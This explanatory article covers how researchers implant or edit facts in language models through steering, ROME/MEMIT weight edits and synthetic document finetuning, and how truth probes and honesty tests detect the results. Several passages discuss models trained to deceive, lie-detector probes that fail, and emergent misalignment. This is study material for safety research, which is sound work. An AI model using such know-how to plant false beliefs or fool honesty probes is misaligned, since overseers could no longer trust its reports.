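# Changing a language model's beliefs: side effects on honesty and consistency, and how to test for them

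## What it means to change a model's belief

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. In learning to do this, it picks up many facts, such as that Paris is in France or that cakes bake at about 350°F. Researchers can change individual facts the model has learned, either by altering the model itself or by intervening in its calculations while it runs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how deeply models take up implanted facts, describes this kind of control as a potentially powerful tool for AI safety. But changing one fact can also have unintended effects, such as changing related facts or how honestly the model reports what it takes to be true.

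### Tokens, layers and weights

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the vector at each position. The model uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". After this prompt, "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one.

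Each layer reads the running vector at a position, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position and runs through 32 layers. The values in the residual stream for a given text are called activations, and the model computes them again each time it processes the text.

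Weights are the stored numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. During training, the developer runs passages of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A later phase, called fine-tuning, makes the model conversational. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, so every new conversation starts from the same state.

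### Four ways to change a belief

The simplest method is to state the claim in the prompt. Activation steering adds a vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to the residual stream while the model runs. A weight edit makes a small, targeted change to the model's weights to replace one fact. AlphaEdit, the editing method that Slocum and colleagues tested, takes an instruction that replaces a subject's old object with a new one, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. Training changes the weights more freely. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the training method in the same study, the model learns from tens of thousands of generated documents, such as articles and textbook pages, that all assume the chosen claim is true.

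| Method | What it alters | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model reads | While the text stays in the conversation |
| Activation steering | The activations, during the run | While the operator keeps adding the vector |
| Weight edit | A small, selected part of the weights' values | Until someone changes or replaces the weights |
| Training | The weights, without restriction to one stored fact | Until someone changes or replaces the weights |

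Steering can still influence a conversation after the vector is switched off, because the text the model wrote under steering stays in the context and the model keeps reading it. Steering also leaves the original fact in the weights, so an answer can draw on both the old belief and the new one.

### When a model believes something

Philosophers disagree about whether a program can believe anything, but much of that dispute doesn't need to be settled here. Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, which allows treating a system as having beliefs when doing so predicts its behaviour. A thermostat doesn't need this treatment, because a simpler description predicts its behaviour just as well.

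Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned a closely related idea into a measurement. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they made 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stood behind all 16 answers as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j the assumed relation was

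logit Pr(yes | z) = c_j + b_j · logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and c_j and b_j are constants for that request. After inferring z from some of the answers, they predicted the others. For highly capable models the predictions ranked the withheld answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, while weaker models did much worse. One number could hardly do this if the model settled each request from scratch.

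This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for capable models, at least for questions with two possible answers. It does not show what produces the behaviour, because a model playing a role consistently enough would also produce a stable z.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in a model's internal representations, partly for practical reasons. Researchers can test a person's beliefs by offering bets with real money, but a model cannot collect winnings. However, researchers can read and modify all of a model's activations, which they cannot do with a person. (Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that behaviour has since become a better guide than this argument implies, because the probabilities that capable models state were fairly good measures of z.) Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like,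 and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded representation to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because on any usable list of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that scientists accept or that are easy to look up. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested a decoding method that scored over 80 per cent on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added sentences containing "not".

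Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it is not, and rewording a claim without changing its meaning should make no difference. Coherence is also insufficient, since the property "most Westerners believe it" can pass much the same tests. Uniformity requires one way of decoding to work across subjects, from city locations to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that this requirement is partly a matter of convenience. A model might track the truth in a different way for every topic, but researchers would then have no practical way to decode its beliefs.

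Use is the hardest condition to check. The model must draw on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose it advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation functioned as a belief.

An implanted belief is false by design, but this does not conflict with the accuracy condition. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy on suitable test questions to establish that the decoding works, and they expect the same decoding to find false beliefs later. A researcher can therefore calibrate the decoding on ordinary facts and then apply it to the altered one.

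A workable definition combines behavioural and internal criteria. A model believes a claim if it consistently acts on the claim, reasons from it and represents it internally as true. This definition doesn't imply consciousness. Some cases are hard to classify because a model meets one criterion but fails another, and there are many such cases among altered models.

### How a truth probe works

The usual instrument for the internal part is a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads activations and scores a statement as true or false. To build one, a researcher collects plain statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false counterparts, and feeds them to the model one by one. For each statement the researcher records the residual stream at a chosen layer, usually at the final token, where information from the whole sentence has gathered. Poulis and colleagues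 subtract the average activation μ from each recorded vector h and fit a weight vector w so that

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The vector w is then the truth direction at that layer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, favour an even simpler recipe, which takes the average activation for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones.

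Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. They took directions learned from statements about cities and added them to the activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary, to see whether the model would label these TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. In a model with 13 billion weights, the difference of averages scored 0.85 for changing false to true and 0.97 for the reverse. A fitted probe of the first type, trained on the same statements, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. So a direction can sort statements correctly without being one the model relies on.

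However, in the same experiment, a direction learned from text that was only probable or improbable, with no facts in it, still scored 0.70 for turning false into true. Marks and Tegmark don't explain this result, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

### Why a positive reading is not proof of belief

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which is seldom truth alone. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities and found near-perfect scores from the fourth layer onwards. But when applied to negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones, because they had learned something about the form of the sentence. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem, so the result can depend on the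 choice of layer.

Following instructions also correlates with truth, so a probe can confuse the two. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. Two other tests set truth against how probable an answer was and against what an assigned character privately believed. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed them all, which suggests that better data can remove at least the confusions that researchers have thought of.

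The opposite error can make a belief seem to vanish. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret digit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot distinguish the true digit from the expected answer, because the two are always the same. On conversations with rivals, where a trained model always answered falsely, this probe ranked a case where the digit was 1 above a case where it was 0 with a frequency of only 0.006, almost perfectly reversing the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same measure and the same activations, so the information was still there. However, the prompt states the digit, and the second probe may have read a leftover copy of it. Decoding information from a model's activations does not show that the model believes or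 uses it.

Finally, a probe reading may depend on when in a conversation it is taken. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a dialogue about machine consciousness to a model and tracked its internal scores for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). Over the dialogue, answers that had scored as factual began to score as non-factual and vice versa, while general science questions kept roughly their original scores. A probe reading taken after steering therefore needs to be compared with one from an unsteered model at the same point in the same conversation.

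On its own, a probe reading shows only that something correlated with truth is present at one layer and one moment. It is stronger evidence of belief when it holds for negated statements and under different instructions, passes a causal test, and agrees with the model's behaviour.

### Honesty, truthfulness and consistency

Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model altered to say that cakes bake at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F, so the statement is false. Truthfulness is agreement between what a model asserts and the facts, so the model is untruthful on this point regardless of its internal state.

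A model is honest when what it asserts matches what it represents as true. If it has come to believe the temperature is 450°F and says so, it is honest but wrong. If it represents 350°F as true and says 450°F, it is not honest. It is also dishonest if it now represents 450°F as true but answers 350°F, even though that answer is correct.

A model is consistent if its answers to related questions don't contradict one another. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives 450°F as the baking temperature for cake when asked directly, but then writes code for a smart oven with a cake setting of 350°F. If it used 450°F everywhere, it would be consistent, but this wouldn't show whether it was honest.

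Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty actually measure whether a model's beliefs are correct. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it, their benchmark first elicits what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. On this benchmark, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

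The distinction matters for altered models because the same sentence can come from different internal states. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned a reflex, with no internal sign that the statement is false, in which case neither "honest" nor "lying" fits well. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of these models held beliefs that contradicted their supposed lies. Checking for such beliefs is partly circular, because verifying a hidden belief already requires some sort of working lie detector.

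Von Klinski and colleagues measure lying against the model's default belief, meaning the answer that the ordinary assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. This counts a model role-playing a flat-earther as lying, even though it is faithful to its part. The measure is sensible for protecting users from falsehoods, but it needs care once someone has changed the belief itself. A model that now sincerely believes the 450°F figure would seem to be lying if judged by its old belief. A test of honesty therefore has to compare the model's answers with what it represents as true after the change.

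Before asking whether an intervention made a model dishonest, we have to ask whether it changed the model's belief or only what the model asserts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that both happen. They had models adopt historical characters such as Darwin, then measured how far claims from the character's era, now known to be false, moved towards the region where the model represents true statements. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a character's answers moved these claims by only 0.05, although the model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time. A deeper form of character training moved them by 0.12. In a model with emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad examples had produced broadly harmful behaviour, false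 claims about historical atrocities moved by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test steering towards a chosen fact, and they acknowledge that their probes may track something close to belief, such as plausibility. Still, the gap between how often the model spoke as the character and how little its representations moved is hard to explain by measurement alone. An intervention that changes only assertions makes the model say things at odds with what it represents as true, whereas a belief-level manipulation, which changes what the model treats as true, can leave it honest but less truthful.

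### Proper consequences and side effects

When a model's belief changes, other beliefs that depend on it should change too. If cakes baked at 450°F, recipes would differ, commercial bakeries would need different safety rules, and ovens might wear out sooner. Slocum and colleagues test for such changes, for example by asking a model to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. An edit that doesn't produce these changes is incomplete.

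A side effect is any change to the model beyond the target belief and its proper consequences. While developing their training method, Slocum and colleagues found that the model brought up the implanted fact too readily in reply to unrelated questions. They reduced the problem by starting each generated document with a marker and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Misstating the boiling point of water or concealing beliefs on other subjects would be more serious side effects.

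The line between the two is not always clear in advance. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square does not settle whether a year on Earth would have a different length or whether some other mechanism would preserve it. Slocum and colleagues therefore write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, and implant the whole description. Similarly, in the cake example, the person making the edit must decide beforehand whether bread now bakes hotter too. Otherwise, a changed answer about bread could count equally well as a success or as damage.

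## Steering a factual answer at inference time, and why the output can be mixed

Suppose someone wants to use activation steering to make a model treat Sydney, instead of Canberra, as the capital of Australia. The choices at each step of the procedure affect whether the model names Sydney as the capital, and whether its answers to every other question that depends on this fact are consistent with that.

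### How steering works

The first step is to collect two sets of prompts that differ in the belief of interest. In the Australian case, one set would bring the model to the point of writing "Sydney" and the other to the point of writing "Canberra". The researcher runs both sets through the model, records the residual stream at a chosen layer, and averages the recordings within each set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

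v = μ(Sydney) − μ(Canberra).

Averaging over many prompts removes much of what is specific to any one prompt, such as its wording. Activation addition (ActAdd), an early method from 2023, uses one pair of prompts. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) instead uses 500 generated responses for each side of the contrast. It steers towards broad concepts such as joy and evil, and takes the contrasting responses from either the opposite concept or an empty prompt.

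When the model processes a new question, the operator replaces the vector h at the chosen layer and position with

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the steering strength. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a negative α pushes the model away from the new answer. The later layers then carry on from h′, using the same weights as before.

### Choosing the layer, position and strength

A vector can have a large effect at one layer and position and almost none at another. To find where activations influence the answer, Marks and Tegmark gave a 13-billion-parameter model two statements to judge as true or false, one that Chicago is in Canada and one that Toronto is. They copied the residual stream from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and one position at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE. The copied activations mattered at the city's name, at the end of the statement,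 and just before the answer. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the activations at the end of the statement probably represented the model's judgement of its truth, so they took their truth directions from there.

The best token position for building a steering vector also varies with the target. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and kinds of expertise. Every prompt ended with the same few tokens, which introduce the model's turn. Vectors built from activations at the first of these tokens worked for about 75 per cent of the fears and 73 per cent of the moods. Vectors built from activations two tokens later worked for about 10 per cent of the fears but 99 per cent of the moods. Choosing the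 token automatically for each layer raised the average success rate from 49 to 78 per cent. The study tested concepts, not facts, but its results are a reason not to conclude from one failed attempt that steering cannot change an answer.

The operator must also decide where to add the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it at every position of the prompt, while others add it only at the last position, or at each token the model generates.

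Strength has no common scale, because the effect of a given α depends on the length of v. One study may therefore use strengths between −1 and 1 while another goes up to 200. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the highest strength at which the model still works properly, then searching below it for the strength that has the most effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. They also show that the best strength varies from prompt to prompt, which is a problem when changing one fact across many questions.

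### From truth in general to particular facts

Early work on steering and factual accuracy tried to make models more truthful overall. In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention. Marks and Tegmark describe the method as training linear probes on a model's activations to detect truthfulness, and shifting those activations along the difference between the averages for true and false examples. Some of Li and colleagues' test questions were deliberately misleading.

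Adding a truth direction, as Marks and Tegmark did, only changes whether the model judges a statement already in the prompt to be true or false. If the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", the direction does not specify which city should replace Canberra. Changing a particular factual answer requires a vector that encodes the new answer.

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a steering method for editing facts. The paper argues that earlier methods generalise poorly because they treat a fact as a single prompt. An edit that names a new US president, for example, should change how the model completes both "The US president is" and "The son of the US president is".

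For each edit, SAKE therefore uses many prompts. A language model writes about 100 paraphrases of the original prompt and, for the tests on implied facts, between 10 and about 50 prompts about the edit's consequences. Running the unedited model on these prompts without any added instruction gives the source activations. To get the target activations, Scialanga and colleagues precede each prompt with an instruction to avoid the old answer and repeat a sentence containing the new one. The unedited model is then about to write the new answer, and SAKE tries to reproduce its activations at that point without the instruction.

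SAKE works on the last layer's activation at the final token. Instead of simply adding a vector, it replaces h with Ah + b, where

A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2) and b = μₜ − Aμₛ.

Here μₛ and μₜ are the averages of the source and target activations, and Σₛ and Σₜ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the activations spread around those averages. The formula gives the source activations the same average and spread as the target ones. Ordinary steering, h + (μₜ − μₛ), matches only the averages.

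Applying this change to every prompt would disrupt unrelated answers, so SAKE first checks whether a prompt concerns the edited fact. It measures how far the prompt's representation is from the average representation of the prompts used for the edit, and intervenes only if the distance is below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more paraphrases, but also more questions that the edit should not affect.

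### How well SAKE works

Scialanga and colleagues tested SAKE on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion), both small and old by current standards. For comparison, they also tested a method that used the same prompts and scope check but added a single vector. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each method produced the required answer.

| Type of prompt | GPT2-XL, SAKE | GPT2-XL, one vector | Llama 2, SAKE | Llama 2, one vector |
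|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 97 | 85 | 98 | 91 |
| Paraphrase | 85 | 35 | 82 | 41 |
| Another name for the subject | 55 | 53 | 53 | 50 |
| A further fact about the new answer | 50 | 48 | 44 | 21 |
| The subject described indirectly | 33 | 32 | 28 | 21 |

The first two rows come from 2,000 edits in one dataset, and the others from 885 edits in another. The fourth row covers questions such as who the new president's son is. The fifth covers prompts that identify the subject by a description, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" for the musician Prince.

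SAKE's clearest advantage is on paraphrases, where it also beat ROME, a weight-editing method, by 11 points on GPT2-XL and 14 on Llama 2. It did less well on implied facts, succeeding on at most half of those that required a second step. Even these successes need careful interpretation, because SAKE receives prompts about consequences along with their intended answers. A correct answer about the president's son does not show that the edited model worked it out, since the model that wrote the prompts may have supplied it.

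Scialanga and colleagues also tested 150 edits by adding text that questioned the new answer or insisted on the old one. SAKE still produced the new answer in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, whereas stating the new fact in the prompt worked in at most 4 per cent. This is probably because SAKE changes the activation after the model has read the objection, so the objection is unlikely to undo the change.

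However, SAKE's edits can persist without being precise. On questions about the same subject that the edit should not have affected, SAKE preserved the original output only 58 per cent of the time on GPT2-XL and 57 per cent on Llama 2. Scialanga and colleagues write that SAKE beats ActAdd on every measure in this test, but in their results ActAdd scores slightly higher on this measure on Llama 2, at 59 per cent. They acknowledge that the prompts for an edit may not represent everything it should affect. The method also does not handle reversed questions, such as asking which country has Sydney as its capital after an edit to the capital of Australia.

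### Why the answers mix

Steering leaves the original fact in the weights, so a steered model asked about Australia's capital still retrieves information that favours "Canberra" and adds it to the residual stream. The steering vector adds information that favours "Sydney" to the same stream. The final scores depend on both, so the model answers "Sydney" only where the vector's contribution outweighs the retrieved information.

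Experiments on competing sources of information show that this balance varies. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) tests whether steering can change which source a model uses when generating code if its stored knowledge conflicts with the prompt, for example about an outdated function. It reports that success depends on both the task and the source that the steering vector favours.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that the original response can even return while steering continues. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards the unrelated topic of body positions. The model first discussed standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability, with a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

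Such successful restarts occurred in 3.8 per cent of the steered responses from this model, and in under 1 per cent of those from four smaller models. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. The model was probably reacting mainly to its own off-topic text, since an unsteered model given a similar off-topic opening restarted even more often. But after a restart, the steered model stayed on topic better than the relevant text in its context could fully explain. McKenzie and colleagues steered towards irrelevant topics rather than false facts, so this is only indirect evidence about how a stored fact competes with a steering vector.

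The second cause of mixing is that some questions need more steering than others. A model's final scores for possible next tokens are called logits. If "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by g logits, and each unit of α reduces that lead by s, then "Sydney" overtakes it at

α* = g / s.

A question can have a high threshold because the old answer starts with a large lead or because the vector reduces that lead only slightly per unit of strength. If two related questions have different thresholds, then at any strength between those thresholds, the new answer is more likely for one question and the old answer is more likely for the other.

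There is good evidence that the logit gap can change linearly with steering strength, at least over a limited range. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered models towards personas, such as a psychopathic one, and asked whether they would make particular statements. The log-odds of the persona's answer rose roughly in proportion to steering strength, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve. A formula that combined steering strength with the number of examples in the prompt predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98. But Bigelow and colleagues assumed that steering has the same effect on every question and fitted their formula to averages, so their results don't show whether two questions about one fact respond equally.

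In a real model there are reasons to expect that they won't. When the operator adds a vector at a middle layer, the later layers process it together with the rest of the prompt. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' notation, the final logits are

y(α) = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ,

where LN rescales the vector, W turns it into a score for each token, and R(α) collects everything else that contributes to the final logits, including the later layers' response to the vector. Both R(α) and the rescaling depend on the prompt, so the same vector can move the gap by different amounts.

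SAKE's comparison with a single vector shows that mixing can occur even without this. Scialanga and colleagues add the vector after all the layers have run, just before the final linear step, so it changes the logit gap between any two given tokens by the same amount for every prompt. Yet on Llama 2 the vector worked for 91 per cent of the original prompts and only 41 per cent of paraphrases. SAKE used the same scope check and succeeded on 82 per cent of paraphrases, so the check cannot explain the difference. For at least 41 per cent of paraphrases, the vector must have been applied but been too weak or pointed in the wrong direction. If two wordings start with different logit gaps, the same change can produce the new fact for one and fail for the other.

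### An illustration: moving the capital to Sydney

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an unsteered model favours "Canberra" over "Sydney" by 3 logits when someone asks for Australia's capital, and by the same amount when someone asks where its parliament sits. Steering reduces the first gap by 1 for each unit of α and the second by only 0.3. If no other answer has a meaningful chance, the probabilities of "Sydney" are

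P(capital) = σ(−3 + α) and P(seat of parliament) = σ(−3 + 0.3α).

At α = 6, these are σ(3), or about 95 per cent, and σ(−1.2), or about 23 per cent. If someone asks the two questions in separate conversations, there is therefore about a 0.95 × 0.77 = 73 per cent chance that the model will say Sydney is the capital but parliament sits in Canberra. The next table shows the results at other strengths.

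| α | Sydney as capital | Sydney as seat of parliament | Sydney as capital, Canberra as seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 11% | 45% |
| 6 | 95% | 23% | 73% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 5% |

Removing randomness from the answers would not remove the inconsistency. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it names Sydney as the capital and Canberra as the seat of parliament at every steering strength between 3 and 10.

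These two answers are logically compatible, because a country's parliament can sit outside its capital. The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, for example, but its parliament sits in The Hague. The steered model is inconsistent only if the intended change moves the whole government to Sydney, including parliament, rather than just the title of capital. In that case, the two answers rely on incompatible descriptions of Australia.

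The calculation also assumes separate conversations. Within one conversation, the first answer would be in the model's context when it gave the second, and "Sydney is the capital" might make it more likely to place parliament there too. This is plausible because Bigelow and colleagues found that steering and examples in a prompt had additive effects on the log-odds. A steered model could therefore look more consistent within a single conversation than it is across many users.

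### What happens as the strength rises

At low steering strengths, the model usually keeps giving its original answers, but the probabilities of the possible answers change. In the example, the chance of naming Sydney as the capital rises from 5 to 50 per cent before Sydney becomes the most probable answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found, in a simplified mathematical model and in tests on real language models, that even weak steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small strengths, this loss grows roughly in proportion to α².

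As the steering strength rises further, the model starts to give mixed answers. If it is asked the same question repeatedly, it can sometimes give the old answer and sometimes the new one, especially near the threshold where its answer to that question switches. It can also give the old answer to some questions about the fact and the new answer to others, because their thresholds differ. Once the strength exceeds all of these thresholds, the model gives the new answer throughout, provided it can still write coherently.

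There may be no strength that achieves this. In the example, α = 6 is enough to make Sydney the capital 95 per cent of the time, but the question about parliament needs α = 20 to reach the same figure. The model might stop working well somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports tests of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet, using 29 directions mostly related to social bias and politics. Accuracy on general knowledge questions held up fairly well at strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply beyond that range. (The strengths in the invented example are not on the same scale.)

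At very high strengths, the text becomes incoherent. The vector αv becomes so much larger than the rest of the residual stream that, after the final rescaling, almost nothing depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a standard transformer, the logits approach fixed values set by the direction of v. When they steered towards joy at α = 200, the most probable next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". As the strength increased, most tokens related to a concept became more probable at first, then less probable as a few others gained most of the probability. Increasing the strength indefinitely therefore does not reliably produce a particular answer, and can even make that answer less likely.

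Other results suggest that facts are unusually hard to steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering with prompting across several kinds of behaviour. Steering did at least as well as prompting for personality traits, but much worse for imitating public figures. Coherence scores averaged 49.3 across all steered responses, compared with about 88 for prompting. Imitating someone and replacing one fact are different tasks, but both require specific knowledge and not just a general style.

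### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours. Its researchers had found a pattern in the model's activations that appeared when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or included a picture of it. They call such patterns features, and they made the steered version by strengthening this one.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a steered model that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in its replies to most questions. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The model still knew about money and stories, and it combined that knowledge with the imposed topic within the same reply.

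The mixture could also produce false claims. When users asked the model what it imagined it looked like, it would probably answer that it looked like the Golden Gate Bridge. *Golden Gate Claude* (Willison, 2024) reports that when the writer and programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the pelican's "striking orange color". The model was still suggesting pet names, but it had apparently attributed the bridge's colour to the bird.

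Golden Gate Claude's output was mixed, but it isn't a clean example of changing a factual belief. Anthropic made the model focus more on the bridge without specifying a new claim about it, such as that it was in another city. The model's description of itself comes closest to an altered belief, though the replies alone don't show whether the model represented that description as true.

### Measuring contradictions

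A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures how often a steered model's answers about one fact contradict each other. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) is the closest. It identifies subjects on which a model prefers different answers in English and another language, then builds a vector that favours the other language's answer. It uses steering to reduce inconsistency between languages, and does not address whether steering makes answers about a fact and its consequences disagree.

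The gap fits a wider pattern. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 papers on methods that adjust models without further training, including several forms of steering, and found that the papers rarely analysed side effects.

Scialanga and colleagues' results show that steering can succeed on a direct question and fail on an implied one, but they do not show how often a steered model contradicts itself. The direct and implied questions came largely from different sets of edits, and failing an implied question does not necessarily mean the model gave the old answer. Measuring contradictions would require asking both questions about the same edit, in separate conversations and at several steering strengths, and comparing the answers with the unsteered model's.

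## Editing one fact in the weights

A weight edit replaces the old answer where it is stored, rather than counteracting it each time the model runs. Locate-and-edit methods find the weights that a model uses to recall a fact, then calculate a small change to them. These methods reliably change the targeted fact but are much less reliable at updating the facts that depend on it.

### How ROME changes a fact

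Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens. Then they restored one activation at a time to its original value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward network, the small neural network inside each layer, contributed much more to this recovery than attention did.

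Meng and colleagues therefore treat the feed-forward network as a store of keys and values. Its first half turns the residual stream at the subject's last token into a key vector k that identifies the subject. Its second half, a matrix W, multiplies the key to produce a value v = Wk, which contains facts about the subject. The network adds v to the residual stream, and attention in later layers copies the information to the end of the prompt.

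Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), gives one key a new value. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it needs a key k₁ for the tower and a value v₁ that makes the model answer "Rome". It gets k₁ by placing the tower's name after 50 short random openings and averaging the keys that result. It finds v₁ by searching for the output that makes "Rome" most probable, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". ROME then replaces W with

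W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ, where Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁).

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text. C describes which directions ordinary keys tend to point in. The change to W is "rank one", meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

Multiplying W′ by k₁ gives exactly v₁. For any other key k, the output changes by

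(v₁ − Wk₁) · (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

The fraction is 1 for the tower's own key and 0 for a key with no similarity to it by this measure. A subject with a similar key, perhaps another Paris landmark, receives part of the tower's new value.

In practice this spillover is small for a single edit. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, and tested ROME on 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 100 per cent of the edited prompts, after rounding, and 96 per cent of paraphrases. For prompts about neighbouring subjects, where the old answer was still correct, the old answer was more probable in 78 per cent of cases before editing and 75 per cent afterwards.

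The edit depends on the subject's name, however. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. An edited model can therefore give mixed output, as a steered one can, because the old belief survives wherever the model reaches it through a different key. (The rank-one change also leaves a trace in the weights, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.)

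### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduces MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers and can handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. It places the keys of all the new facts side by side in a matrix K₁ and their intended values in V₁. A second matrix, K₀, holds the keys of knowledge to preserve. The change to W in an edited layer is

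Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁.

R is the difference between the values the layer should produce for the new facts and the values it produces now. The formula minimises the total squared error across the new and preserved facts. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME and MEMIT share this objective, but ROME requires the layer to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows an approximation.

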